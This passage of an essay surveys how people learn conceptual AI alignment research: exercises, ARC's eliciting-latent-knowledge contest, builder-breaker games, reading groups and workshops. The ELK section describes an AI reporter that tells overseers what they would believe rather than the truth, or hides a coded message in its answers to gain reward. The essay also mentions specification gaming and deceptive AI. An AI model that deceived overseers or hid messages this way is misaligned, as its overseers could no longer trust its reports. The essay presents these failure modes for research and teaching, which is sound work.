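A teacher could mark that calculation, but all three answers may be right, and nobody has a key that ranks them by how much they would matter in a real system. The exercise is also easier than the research it prepares students for. They know from its wording that CIRL fails, so they practise finding reasons for somebody else's conclusion. They would learn more from a mix of sound and flawed proposals, but no proposal is known to solve alignment.

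Some readers worried about absorbing other people's framings. One thought Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* might have done net harm by introducing distinctions that were hard to set aside, and particularly liked Ngo's questions that ask for an alternative way to set up a problem. Another had tried alone to rethink basic terms such as "objective", and found the work "slow and feedback-impoverished". The worry about framings is close to Popper's objection to exercises, and the second reader's experience suggests why people accept the standard terms anyway.

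### The diamond in the vault

One of Ngo's three-star items is to write an entry for a prize contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, posed in a report. In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating a complicated set of traps and controls. People watch the diamond through a camera, but a thief might tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there.

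One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show, and may represent the tampering internally. ARC wants to train another part, the reporter, to answer people's questions using the information the predictor holds. People can train the reporter on cases where they know the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator reports what happened, as the predictor represents it. A human simulator works out what a person looking at the camera's picture would believe, and gives that answer.

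| What happens | Camera shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | Yes | No |

The student has to invent a training method that favours the direct translator. ARC lets a critic assume that the human simulator is far simpler and faster to run, so a method that only selects for simple reporters will produce the human simulator instead.

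ARC's *ELK prize results* groups the entries by the counterexamples that defeated them. Some entrants noticed that the human simulator always gives the same answer when the picture is the same, so they proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. In ARC's counterexample, the reporter uses that internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the events that would fit the picture, then describes that event. Its answers vary enough to earn the reward but have nothing to do with the theft.

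Random answers should be useless to anyone else, so another group of entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when a second AI could use its answers, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. A true account of the vault should help with that, but the reporter could also send information in code. For example, "Yes, it's there" and "The diamond is there, yes" could mean different things to the second AI.

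The reporter could also hide a code in its answers to questions that people can't check. Suppose somebody tampers with the camera 1% of the time. An honest answer to "Has anyone tampered with it?" is nearly always no, and carries only about 0.08 bits of information on average, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. A reporter that ignored the truth and used yes and no equally often as a code could send a full bit, about 12 times as much, and would earn a higher reward than an honest one.

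Entrants tried to prevent this by limiting the reporter to a few possible answers and requiring those answers to be consistent with one another. ARC replied that the reporter could still use facts that nothing else depends on, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Banning questions about the moon wouldn't be enough, because the camera's picture also doesn't settle whether somebody has tampered with the camera. The reporter could therefore build its code from its answers to that question, which is the one people most want answered.

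Sam Marks, one of the prize winners, instead proposed penalising abrupt changes in the reporter's answers during training. In his example, a thief covers the camera with a fake picture in one second, and each later thief takes half as long as the one before, until the switch falls between two frames. The human simulator then changes abruptly from "stolen" to "safe" between two nearly identical thefts, while the direct translator doesn't. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes the predictor but greatly changes the world it describes, so an honest reporter would also have to change its answers abruptly.

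### How ARC marked the entries

Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning proposal had to survive every counterexample that ARC had already described, so entrants could check their ideas against those counterexamples. ARC offered $5,000 for any proposal that survived them and up to $50,000 for one that seemed especially promising or took a new idea to defeat. Entrants could also send in a rough outline and, if ARC had time, learn whether it was likely to qualify. ARC said that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

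ARC awarded prizes for proposals, although nobody solved the problem. In a first round of judging, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. For the contest that ran in January and February 2022, it reported a total of 197 proposals, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, worth $274,000 in total.

ARC was surprised by how many entrants had thought of the same approaches, most of which it had already considered. That is encouraging for teaching with ELK. If people working separately arrive at the same few ideas, and the same few counterexamples defeat them, then proposals may fall into clusters that a student can learn to recognise from examples. However, the entrants had all read the same report, which included examples of possible strategies, and this could also explain the convergence.

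The marking still depended on ARC's judgement. ARC gave only an honourable mention to proposals that a simple code could defeat, because it thought such codes would almost always be available. It gave prizes to proposals that only the harder counterexample could defeat, because that counterexample needed an extra pessimistic assumption about the world. Another judge might have set a different threshold. ARC admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest. It also warned that the lack of a prize wasn't a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

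Entrants also had to accept ARC's worst-case standard, under which one imaginable failure is enough to reject a proposal. ARC says the situations where proposals fail this way may or may not come up in practice. Someone could become very good at ELK without considering whether that standard suits the systems people are building. The prizes also don't show how much anyone learned, because the winners included experienced researchers such as Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations.

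### Builders and breakers

ARC's report presents its method as a dialogue between a Builder, who proposes plans, and a Breaker, who looks for ways they could fail. Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* recommends applying the same game to the whole problem of avoiding an AI catastrophe. Once players have a vague plan that seems plausible, they ask which terms they would have to define before anyone could judge it properly. Words like "agent" and "optimisation" come up repeatedly, which Demski sees as a reason to study them.

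Demski doesn't require a plan to survive the worst case. If a plan works as long as at least one of ten coins lands heads, Breaker can object that they might all land tails. The chance is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high when the plan is supposed to prevent a catastrophe. With a billion coins, that outcome is so unlikely that Breaker would need a better objection. Demski thinks the best counterexamples rule out as many similar plans as possible.

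Lauro Langosco's *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) works through an example in which Builder proposes an "oracle", an AI that makes predictions and never acts in the world. Breaker points out that six months later a rival company might build a dangerous AI that does act, and the oracle would do nothing to stop it. Builder then suggests training the oracle to warn of such projects and to predict which arguments would persuade the rival to stop, which Breaker can attack in turn. When the players can't repair the plan, even with other people's help, Langosco congratulates them on finishing the exercise and tells them to start again with a new idea.

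Langosco recommends the game as a substitute for the feedback that researchers in other fields get from failed experiments and proofs. The feedback is only as good as the person playing Breaker. A beginner who can't find a flaw may have a sound plan or may have missed something, so Langosco tells people to show their plans to others. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (2025), TsviBT tells newcomers to play five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. TsviBT prefers complete plans to single components, since someone who works on one component may not notice that the difficulty has moved to another, but warns that the post gives no evidence for its advice. AFFINE, a training programme, has planned to teach the game.

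In a comment on Demski's post, a researcher who posts as TurnTrout objected that players pile up speculative dangers until they explore only a tiny, contorted part of the possible solutions. Suppose Builder proposes rewarding an AI for approaching diamonds, and Breaker replies that the AI might come to care about the reward itself. TurnTrout thought people too often concluded that ordinary training was hopeless instead of investigating which kinds of training would have that result. Demski answered that Builder's next move could be to run the experiment, and TurnTrout accepted that the objection was to how people usually played. They still disagreed about how much an experiment on current systems would show about far more capable ones, which Breaker can't settle with another counterexample.

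### Practice on easier material

Other exercises don't involve alignment proposals. Each post in John Wentworth's series *Framing Practicum* explains one idea from mathematics and includes an exercise in spotting it in new places. Wentworth thinks the hard part is noticing where an idea applies, and Kuhn thought physics students learned almost exactly this skill from their problems.

The post on stable equilibrium starts with a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after a push. Readers then have 15 to 30 minutes to think of three examples unlike any they have seen. One reader suggested the number of houses on fire in a city, which firefighters keep close to zero. The same reader also suggested a heavy rock, because its weight doesn't tend to change. A closer look showed that the idea applies only partly, since mud caked on the rock will fall off but a piece that somebody breaks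 off won't grow back.

Wentworth asked readers to encourage one another and said that answers didn't have to be good or even correct. That makes it easier to post a bad idea, but some people finish the exercise without knowing whether they have understood. In the comments on a later post in the series, AllAmericanBreakfast's *Framing practicum semistable equilibrium*, one participant doubted that their first example was a true case and was unsure about the second.

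TsviBT writes koans, named after the puzzles of Zen teachers. In *Koan divining alien datastructures from RAM activations*, Green can watch a computer's memory as it runs, but can't use its screen or keyboard. The program uses a hash table, which stores items so that the computer can calculate where each one is without searching through them all. Green has never heard of hash tables. The problem is to find advice that would help Green discover the idea.

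Two characters, Red and Blue, discuss possible answers, and Red in effect marks them. The advice has to speed up Green's search and be general enough to help someone studying an alien computer whose program uses ideas no human has had. Telling Green to look for patterns in the data is too close to "do science", and explaining hash tables is cheating. Blue suggests flying kites until somebody else makes the discovery, which would work but wouldn't speed anything up. Red prefers telling Green to program a computer to do something very useful, because people who do that tend to need hash tables and invent them.

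The koan gives readers two clear tests for an answer, more than most open questions offer. But TsviBT uses it to argue that people won't understand minds by studying brain activity or the insides of neural networks, and should study their own thinking instead. An interpretability researcher might meet both of Red's tests and still reject that conclusion. One reader who thought the piece was great agreed with only about half of it.

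A puzzle game can give firmer feedback. In a workshop exercise described in *Optimistic assumptions, longterm planning, and cope*, people play *Baba Is You* but have to plan a solution before moving around to experiment. When they carry out the plan, they find out which of their assumptions were wrong. The post compares those assumptions with the questionable ones people make in plans for dealing with AI. The game reliably shows whether a plan solves the puzzle, but practising on puzzles may or may not make anyone more careful about alignment.

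### Marking the reasons

Philosophy teachers have long had to mark answers to questions that nobody has settled. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Problem Set 6* (2019), from a course on paradox and infinity, students get credit for both the answer and the justification when a question has a clear answer. Otherwise, the mark depends entirely on the justification, because a teacher can often tell whether the reasons are good even when it is unclear whether the answer is correct.

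The last problem on the sheet moves from calculation to judgement. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that happens on toss n, the player receives $2ⁿ. The expected value is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which has no limit. By a standard assumption of decision theory, a player should therefore be willing to pay any price to play. The sheet asks whether this is the right result and, if it isn't, what is wrong with the assumption.

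A student might reply that no casino could pay the largest prizes. If the casino has 2³⁰ dollars, a little over a billion, the first 30 terms still add up to $30 and the rest add only $1, so the game is worth $31. A marker can check this arithmetic and also ask whether the reply answers the question, since the assumption would still give a strange result for a casino with unlimited money. Another student might argue that an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and both answers could earn full marks.

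A teacher could mark the CIRL question in the same way. The reader who criticised Ngo's linked answer did this by objecting that its assumptions didn't lead to the conclusion. A marking scheme might give credit for stating the assumptions, showing how they lead to a bad outcome and answering the best objection. Two students who disagreed about CIRL could both do well. But a student could also do well with a careful argument for something false, and researchers need to know which of the two students is right.

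### Evidence from argument maps

There is some evidence that people can get better at analysing arguments through set problems. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) studied a 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton. The students read philosophy papers and diagrammed the arguments, using lines to show which claims supported or opposed which. They began by filling in blanks in diagrams and, after four weeks, started drawing whole diagrams themselves.

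A map of the off-switch argument, for instance, would have "the robot will wait" at the top and two claims underneath: the robot is unsure whether its action is good, and it will learn something from the person's decision. The argument needs both claims, so they belong together as one reason. The instructors corrected common errors such as drawing claims like these as two independent reasons, or leaving out an important assumption. They can mark a map on whether it shows what an author argued, even when nobody knows whether the author was right.

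The researchers compared 105 seminar students with 56 other Princeton first-years, using logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Over the semester, the seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the others by about 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). In a smaller comparison, a grader scored 15 essays by seminar students and 44 from a lecture course, without knowing which students had taken the seminar. The seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher (confidence interval 0.26 to 1.48).

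These are large gains for one course, but the researchers couldn't assign students to the seminar at random. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Mapping an Argument*, 100 students wrote application essays for 15 places in the seminar's second year, so those who got in may have been unusually keen or able. Cullen and colleagues tried to allow for this by recruiting people who had wanted to join but couldn't. The seminar group also started with slightly lower scores, which left more room to improve. Adjusting for that reduced the seminar's estimated advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5.

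The maps may not explain all of the improvement either. Students practised for at least ten hours a week in a class of 15 with three instructors, and received detailed written comments on every problem set, often with a model solution. The comparison group had no equivalent training in analysing arguments without diagrams. An alignment course that used the maps without the comments might be much less effective, and comments on that scale take a lot of instructor time unless AI models can write some of them.

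In the review *Argumentative Reasoning*, Ricco (2025) finds compelling evidence that people who are skilled in argument also tend to learn subjects such as science more deeply and to write better. The seminar students worked out the structure of arguments written by professional philosophers. Alignment researchers must also notice when an argument that looks complete depends on an unstated assumption. None of the people who wrote the alignment exercises reports testing whether the exercises improve this skill.

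Such a test would be feasible. Organisers could randomly assign applicants to a few weeks of builder-breaker practice or equal hours of reading, then give them all an old proposal whose flaw others later found. Thornley's first policy for avoiding money pumps would be a suitable proposal. It looked sound until a commenter imagined an agent following it that turns down $10, gambles, wins $1 and then can't accept $9. The organisers could count how many people in each group found the fault. They could also include the corrected policy to see who reported a fault that wasn't there.

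## What do reading groups and workshops offer in place of exercises?

Much of the training in conceptual alignment happens in conversation. Newcomers read papers in small groups, spend weekends or months at workshops, and explain ideas to one another. Without an answer key, they rely on other people's replies to find their mistakes. How well this works depends on what mistakes they can make and whether others would notice them.

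### A week in a reading group

AGI Safety Fundamentals is an online course about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do about as wide a range of tasks as people can. Richard Ngo designed the curriculum, and EA Cambridge ran the course. Ngo's announcement of the early 2022 run, *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), mentions a recent cohort of about 150 participants and 25 facilitators.

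Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* sets eight weeks of reading and a final project. Each week, participants spend about two hours on the readings and one exercise of their choice. They then meet for an hour and a half in groups of four to six, with a facilitator and a list of discussion prompts.

An optional introductory week on machine learning has exercises with answers. In one, participants explain what would happen to a neural network without its nonlinearities, the steps that stop each layer from being a straight-line function. Suppose the first layer turns an input x into 2x + 1, and the second turns its own input h into 3h − 4. Together they give

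3(2x + 1) − 4 = 6x − 1

which is another straight line, so the second layer has added nothing. If a nonlinearity stops the first layer's output from falling below zero, the result stays at −4 until x reaches −½ and only then starts to rise. No single straight line can do that.

Two weeks later, participants have to explain how specification gaming differs from goal misgeneralisation. A robot that earns a point for each piece of rubbish it picks up might tip out its bin and pick the rubbish up again. This is specification gaming, because the designers rewarded the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation, they reward the right thing but the robot learns a different goal that worked equally well in training. For example, if all the rubbish was in the kitchen during training, the robot might learn to go to kitchens. Ngo provides no answer to this exercise, but a facilitator who has understood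 the readings can tell when somebody has confused the two.

The discussion prompts are much harder to mark. In one, Ngo asks how persuasive participants find an argument that compares AGI to aliens with far more advanced technology. Whether the aliens' arrival turned out well or badly would depend mainly on their goals. People can try to shape an AGI's goals, so on this argument they need good techniques for doing it. Someone might object that aliens would arrive all at once, whereas developers can test and correct AI systems as they build them. The facilitator can ask for reasons, but may know no better than the group whether the objection succeeds. EA Cambridge offered facilitators $1,000 for two to three hours a week over eight weeks, which is more likely to secure a well-organised discussion than an expert facilitator.

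Sometimes the curriculum contains the mistake. One participant in the first 2021 cohort had assumed that a superintelligent AI must pursue goals, because developers train AI systems with an objective function. One of Ngo's essays on the reading list showed that this doesn't follow. When Ngo published a revised list, the participant noticed that all the required readings for that week now took large-scale goals for granted. Ngo agreed this was a problem and changed one of the readings. A group that had read only the revised list would have had little reason to question the assumption, even in a lively discussion.

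### The student version

Student groups at Harvard and MIT adapted the course for in-person meetings. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* describes eight two-hour meetings in which participants do all the reading there, so nobody has to discuss a paper they haven't read. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the current version from the MIT group, still assigns no work between meetings.

MAIA sets learning objectives for each week. By the end of *Week 6*, on interpretability and evaluations, participants should be able to distinguish tests of what a model can do from tests of what it tends to do, and to give the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability to detect a deceptive AI. The readings include Dario Amodei's essay on why interpretability matters for safety and end with Neel Nanda's argument that interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should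 be one safeguard among several.

A facilitator can easily check the first of these objectives. For example, a test of whether a model can write malware measures a capability, and a participant who calls it a measure of the model's tendencies is wrong. For the second, the facilitator can check whether a participant has described Nanda's argument accurately, just as the Princeton instructors could mark a map of a philosopher's argument. The participant could meet this objective without deciding whether Nanda is right.

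Reading groups of this kind have usually spent little time on agent foundations. Ngo's 2021 outline included 55 minutes of reading on it, and by early 2023 the topic was an optional replacement for the governance week, according to a participant's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (2023). MAIA's summer 2026 outline has no week on it. These groups are best at teaching the field's vocabulary and giving a sense of who disagrees with whom.

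### MIRI's workshops

MIRI wanted people in agent foundations to start on open questions much sooner. Through its MIRIx programme, MIRI (2014) offered to fund mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers who organised their own workshops. A workshop could be a few friends reading MIRI's papers, writing on whiteboards and going out to dinner, or several days of research on one problem. MIRI would sometimes send a researcher to give tutorials at the first meeting.

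McKnight (2014), in *MIRIxVancouver workshop*, passed on advice that hosts gather at least four people, start with one weekend, form working groups and finish with a silly ritual. Someone else in the same discussion described a weekend workshop where people alternated between studying a topic and working through problems on it that a participant had written up. They called the write-ups "basically critical", which suggests that conversation wasn't always enough.

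MIRI eventually listed 15 local groups, from Kagoshima to Zagreb, and had discontinued the programme by 2024. It said it funded them to get more people thinking about AI safety, to find researchers to invite to its main workshops, and to find researchers to hire. The last two reasons are about selecting people, which is one of the uses of exercises in other fields.

The summer fellowships that MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques, had a similar mix of purposes. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* describes a 16-day program in which 14 attendees spent four days on CFAR's material, two on MIRI's research agenda and three doing research together. The last three days included forecasting practice and one-to-one conversations with researchers. By 2019, the organisers were aiming directly at judgement. CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program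 applications open* (2019) lists noticing gaps in an argument, evaluating proposals for alignment and finding good questions among the skills they hoped to improve.

MIRI's main evidence of success was that the 2015 programme had led it to one full-time and two part-time researchers. A participant in that first programme doubted that anyone had gained new skills, and thought that new ideas, convictions and friends were enough to explain the hires. A defender of the programme replied that they had never claimed it improved the typical participant, and that bringing even one very talented person into the field in three weeks was a resounding success. By that standard, MIRI may well have spent its money wisely. But a programme that taught nothing and only introduced MIRI to people who could already do the work would have had the same result.

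### One person talks, another tries to understand

MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide*, written with the MIRIx groups in mind, explains how to hold a research conversation. MIRI advises groups to spend fewer than half of their meetings, and ideally fewer than a third, on existing material. People list whatever confuses them, split up by topic, talk for 45 minutes, and report back to the group. MIRI suggests that anyone who can't think of a question assume they know how to solve the whole problem and describe the solution until they get stuck.

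At any moment, most of the talking should be between two people. The "transmitter" tries to convey an idea, which can be half-formed or even wrong, and the "receiver" tries to understand it. The receiver restates the idea in different words, looks for at least two interpretations and asks questions to distinguish between them. The receiver should start to attack the idea only once it is reasonably clear.

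Suppose the transmitter says that an agent is anything that keeps the world in a preferred state. The receiver could ask whether an agent only has to correct disturbances or also has to foresee them. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold, but it doesn't turn it on early when snow is forecast. It is an agent on the first interpretation but not on the second. The transmitter now has to choose between them, which makes the definition clearer.

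MIRI also recognises that two people can agree that something makes sense when neither has understood it. It asks the others in the room to catch this and otherwise say little. The method exposes vagueness well and doesn't require an expert. It is less reliable when everyone present finds a clear idea plausible for the same bad reason.

More recent workshops have been for people who already have research to discuss. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* announced five days of talks and breakout sessions at Carnegie Mellon University for 30 to 40 people. Iliad organised another workshop there in March 2026, with about 35 places and topics such as decision theory, causality and world models. A local student who replied to the 2026 announcement was interested but didn't expect to have anything to contribute. A beginner would probably learn a lot from listening, but would have few chances to test their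 understanding.

### Three months to catch up

Dovetail, a small research group in agent foundations, gives newcomers more time. For its first fellowship, it received 14 applications and ended up with four fellows, who earned $25 an hour. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, by the group's founder, estimates that together they did about 1,000 hours of research. They spent most of the first three months learning the background, and the founder extended the fellowship so they could go further.

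During those months, the fellows wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two that set out ideas they hadn't yet formalised. The founder encourages explanations because people discover exactly where their understanding stops when they write one. The fellows wrote no papers, mainly because they didn't yet have results to put in them. In experimental projects, by contrast, the founder says people can train a small model, run a test and have something coherent to report within three months, even if the result isn't what they expected.

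Each fellow chose a different project, which kept them interested but made it harder for anyone to check their work. The founder couldn't keep up with the technical details of all four projects, and wished the fellows had presented their work to one another within the first few weeks. A mentor in this position can still ask useful questions, but an error deep in a proof might go unnoticed until somebody else reads it.

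Dovetail (2026) offered a 10-week fellowship with two to five meetings a week, and this time required a write-up at the end. It expected people to need about six of the ten weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how the concepts relate to the research problems. The application process came close to a judgement exercise. After two interviews, Dovetail paid candidates £200 to spend six to ten hours developing a research proposal, which its leaders assessed.

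Some fellows work on problems whose answers other people can check. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* lists a talk by Santiago Cifuentes that extends a published theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their world. The extension covers agents that act partly at random and worlds they can only partly observe. Changing an assumption and seeing whether the proof still holds is a good way to learn from someone else's result, and another mathematician can check the new proof.

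### A month in a Czech chateau

AFFINE ran a much larger experiment from 28 April to 28 May 2026, bringing 30 participants to a chateau in the Czech countryside. Under the plan in AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), participants would pick topics from a list, study each until they understood it deeply, and teach it to others. AFFINE budgeted $179,520 for the month. It thought the participants would probably produce no clearly promising research, but said it would be disappointed if they didn't come to understand the problem.

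Some researchers who supported the proposal also criticised it sharply. Johannes C. Mayer thought the organisers had no model of how people become good at alignment research. Mayer had tried to teach it and found that people escaped into easier work, such as studying linear algebra, where they knew how to proceed even when the material was hard. Mateusz Bagiński, who was in charge of designing the programme, replied that knowing the existing ideas would help people avoid approaches that predictably fail. The organisers would also try to teach research skills, but didn't expect most participants to acquire them.

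Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as TsviBT, worried that asking participants to present what they had learned would pressure them to have something impressive to show. One remedy would be to give full credit to participants who present a basic question, explain why the obvious answers are unsatisfying and admit they got no further. Benson-Tilsen also expected people to need several years to learn how to approach the problem, with only occasional feedback.

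Linda Linsefors, who has organised other AI safety programmes, objected to a plan to put people into fixed groups of three to five. One of the organisers, plex, agreed that the groups should probably be looser. Fixed groups suit people doing a project together, but participants in a seminar about learning existing ideas benefit from meeting new people to teach.

AFFINE held talks and workshops on four days of the week and left two for participants to organise their own sessions. Participants used an app to mark topics they were willing to explain, and others could book a lesson. Mentors gave talks and advice, but AFFINE says participants gained most of their expertise from one another. It thinks there are too few good mentors for everyone to have one, and that people who depend on a mentor are less likely to set their own direction.

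Peer teaching can catch some mistakes. Abram Demski gave a talk on the varieties of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide once people use it to choose. In the simplest variety, each plan gets a score equal to its true quality plus a random error. If quality and error both follow bell curves centred on zero with the same variance σ², a plan that scores 4 has an expected quality of

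4 × σ² / (σ² + σ²) = 2

because half of a high score is usually luck. A learner who answers 4 has missed the point, and another participant can show them why. If the two of them went on to discuss which variety is most dangerous in a superintelligent AI, they could easily agree on a wrong answer.

### Telling people not to produce anything

The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on their output or on how many concepts they learned. Participants didn't believe it, and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. By one participant's account, the organisers called a compulsory meeting about halfway through and told everyone to stop, because they were paying far too much attention to visible results. This very much impressed the participant, who had never heard of another event doing it. According to AFFINE, the organisers finally got through to participants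 by telling them plainly that they were there for ambitious theory, not for anything they could make significant headway on in a month.

This removes an incentive to choose small, safe problems, which AFFINE blames on how the field awards money and status. It also removes one of the few ways to check whether someone has understood. A person who writes nothing down can keep a confused idea for a month without anyone else noticing. The daily teaching must have reduced this risk, since a confused teacher tends to run into questions they can't answer.

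On average, participants gave AFFINE 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their model of the alignment problem, and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar. Several fellows who worked, or wanted to work, in governance or communication told the organisers that the seminar had been much more useful to them than events about governance.

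AFFINE says that the numbers don't matter. Its goal was for people to think freely about the whole problem, and it believes it achieved this but says it can't measure it. Its best evidence is how often people filled and refilled the whiteboards. That shows that participants spent their time thinking together, as the organisers had hoped, but what they wrote could still have been wrong. The 8.6 has a similar weakness, because a participant who became convinced of something false would also report a large effect on their model.

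The organisers want to run a second seminar in January. They plan to introduce the hard problems earlier and schedule less, so that people have more time at the whiteboard. They also want to learn from MIRI's workshops.

### Explaining a result as the exercise

The main task in the Distillation for Alignment Practicum was distillation, which means rewriting research so that more people can understand it. Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, co-led the practicum. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* describes a six-week trial for people who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals or had equivalent knowledge.

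Participants would work in groups of three or four with a facilitator. In the first two weeks, they would form a hypothesis about what makes an explanation useful and which writing techniques help. They would then choose a piece of research, study it and write about it, finishing a basic version by the end of the fourth week and a full post by the end of the fifth. In the last week, they would review whether their hypothesis had held up. One applicant thought the writing started too late and suggested that everyone write something short in the first week, get feedback and improve it.

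When a participant explains a paper, anyone can check the explanation against the original, which serves as a partial answer key. Suppose a participant writes that a robot in the off-switch game will always wait for the person if it is unsure whether its action is good. A reader who knows the paper can point out the missing assumption, since whether the robot waits also depends on how often the person makes mistakes.

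Readers without expertise can help too. If three of them finish the post and none can say why the person's error rate matters, the explanation has failed, even if every sentence is true. But a participant can explain a bad argument accurately and clearly. To train judgement as well, organisers could ask participants to add what they think is wrong with the original and send these criticisms to its authors, who would have good reason to answer carefully.

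### Looking for evidence

MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, has its own reading lists and discussion questions. But in its *AI Safety Strategy Curriculum*, MATS expects people to improve their research strategy mostly through repeated practice, ideally with good feedback from a mentor or peers. This view is based on experience, and none of the programmes described here reports a test that could confirm it.

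Each format would need a different test. After a reading group, participants could read an unfamiliar paper and write down its argument and its weakest assumption, and a marker who doesn't know who took the course could grade the answers. After a seminar like AFFINE, participants could explain a topic they had learned from another participant to a mentor, who would count the errors. For a fellowship, the best evidence would be research that other people use, which might take years to appear.

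Organisers with more good applicants than places could get a fair comparison group by filling some places by lottery and testing everyone in the draw. With 30 people admitted and 30 left out, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be √(2/30), or about 0.26 standard deviations. A gain as large as the Princeton seminar's 0.71 would probably be detectable. A gain of 0.3 would be worth having, but it would be hard to tell from chance in one seminar of this size.

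## Why do so few exercises for conceptual work exist?

Reading groups and workshops take a lot of people's time and still let mistakes through, which would normally be a good reason to write problem sets. Alignment researchers have written problem sets for proofs but very few for judgement. There are four plausible explanations, and each predicts something different.

Perhaps researchers share no framework. In that case exercises should be rare wherever experts disagree about the basics, and should appear once they agree.

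Another possible reason is that no experiment can settle the claims of conceptual research. If so, exercises should appear when a theory starts to make measurable predictions, even if researchers still disagree about much else.

Funders may simply have paid too few people to write exercises. If so, a funded team should be able to produce a course quickly without a scientific breakthrough.

Finally, the skill may be tacit, meaning people who have it can't fully explain it and newcomers learn it only by working with them. If so, even a well-funded team that agreed on everything would write exercises that failed to teach it.

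### Neither mathematics nor science

Dovetail's founder, Alex Altair, combines the first two explanations in *Agent foundations* (2025). Scientists look for theories that explain what they have observed and make correct new predictions. Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, and the theorems don't have to describe anything real. Altair wants to understand a real phenomenon, agents, almost entirely through mathematics, and doesn't yet know which mathematical objects he should study.

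A teacher therefore cannot use a proof or an experiment to check whether a student has defined agency well.

Altair gives several reasons for not running experiments. The powerful agents that matter most don't exist yet, and building one to study it would be far too dangerous. Current AI models, in Altair's view, don't display the phenomenon. More data might not help either. Chemists needed experiments because everyday observations fit countless theories of matter. With AI, people already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the training algorithms. Altair believes the answers follow from what people already know, much as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms, and the difficulty is working them out.

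Altair's model for this is the theory of computation. Once people had a good definition of computation, they could prove a great deal without checking the results against a machine. Altair doubts that Archimedes could have developed the theory, because nothing in his experience suggested the idea of a computing machine. People in Charles Babbage's nineteenth century could have developed it without knowing anything about transistors, if they had thought it urgent. More recently, researchers worked out a lot of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer.

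### The missing feedback

In the highest-rated reply, an anonymous commenter who doesn't work on AI safety argued that for every simplified model that captures something important about a complicated system, vastly more look similar but fail, and that only testing them against reality can show which is which. People remember the elegant mathematics that later turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Computation might also be an unusually tidy concept, so the success in formalising it is a poor guide to whether agency can be formalised.

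The commenter also disputed the claim that there is nothing to test. Humans are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and current AI models are cheap to experiment on. A theory of agency that applies to neither may not apply to the first powerful AI systems either. One of the most important questions is which parts of a system's behaviour can be described well by modelling it as an agent, and that seems to be an empirical question.

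A reader called aysja replied that many basic scientific concepts began with thought, including Einstein's account of simultaneity, Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity and the Turing machine. Most experiments also lead nowhere, but nobody concludes that experiments are useless. The commenter answered that the successful ideas survived because scientists then tested and repaired them.

Altair then narrowed the original claim, explaining that "experiments" had meant things like running code on neural networks, not checking assumptions against reality or testing a finished theory. After a little more than three years of work, Altair had no theory that made strong enough claims to test, and wouldn't be surprised if developing one took a few more years. This is a reasonable description of early research, but it also explains why there is so little to put in an exercise, since students can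 hardly check predictions that the theory doesn't yet make.

Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations with string theory, which critics fault for describing energies far beyond the reach of any experiment. In Showell's view, agent foundations researchers similarly reason about extreme intelligence, and use humans and existing AI systems mainly as examples to fit their theories to. Early computer scientists, by contrast, could expect to build computers. Altair replied that most researchers in the field don't work by imagining ideal superintelligences, and that the goal was a general theory of agency with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell asked to see those predictions.

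Altair's reply seems to conflict with the original post. If current models don't display the phenomenon, it is hard to see how experiments on them could test a theory of it. If such experiments are possible, they might also help researchers choose between definitions earlier. One participant, Cole Wyeth, did offer a prediction. Wyeth had expected language models to do reasonably well, without extra training, at predicting sequences drawn from the "universal distribution", the idealised mixture of all computable patterns behind AIXI. They apparently do, though Wyeth called the connection very loose.

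### What Turing had to work with

Altair had also written that Alan Turing developed the theory of computability to build better computers. Two readers doubted this. One recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics that David Hilbert had posed. Altair admitted to not being very confident in the claim.

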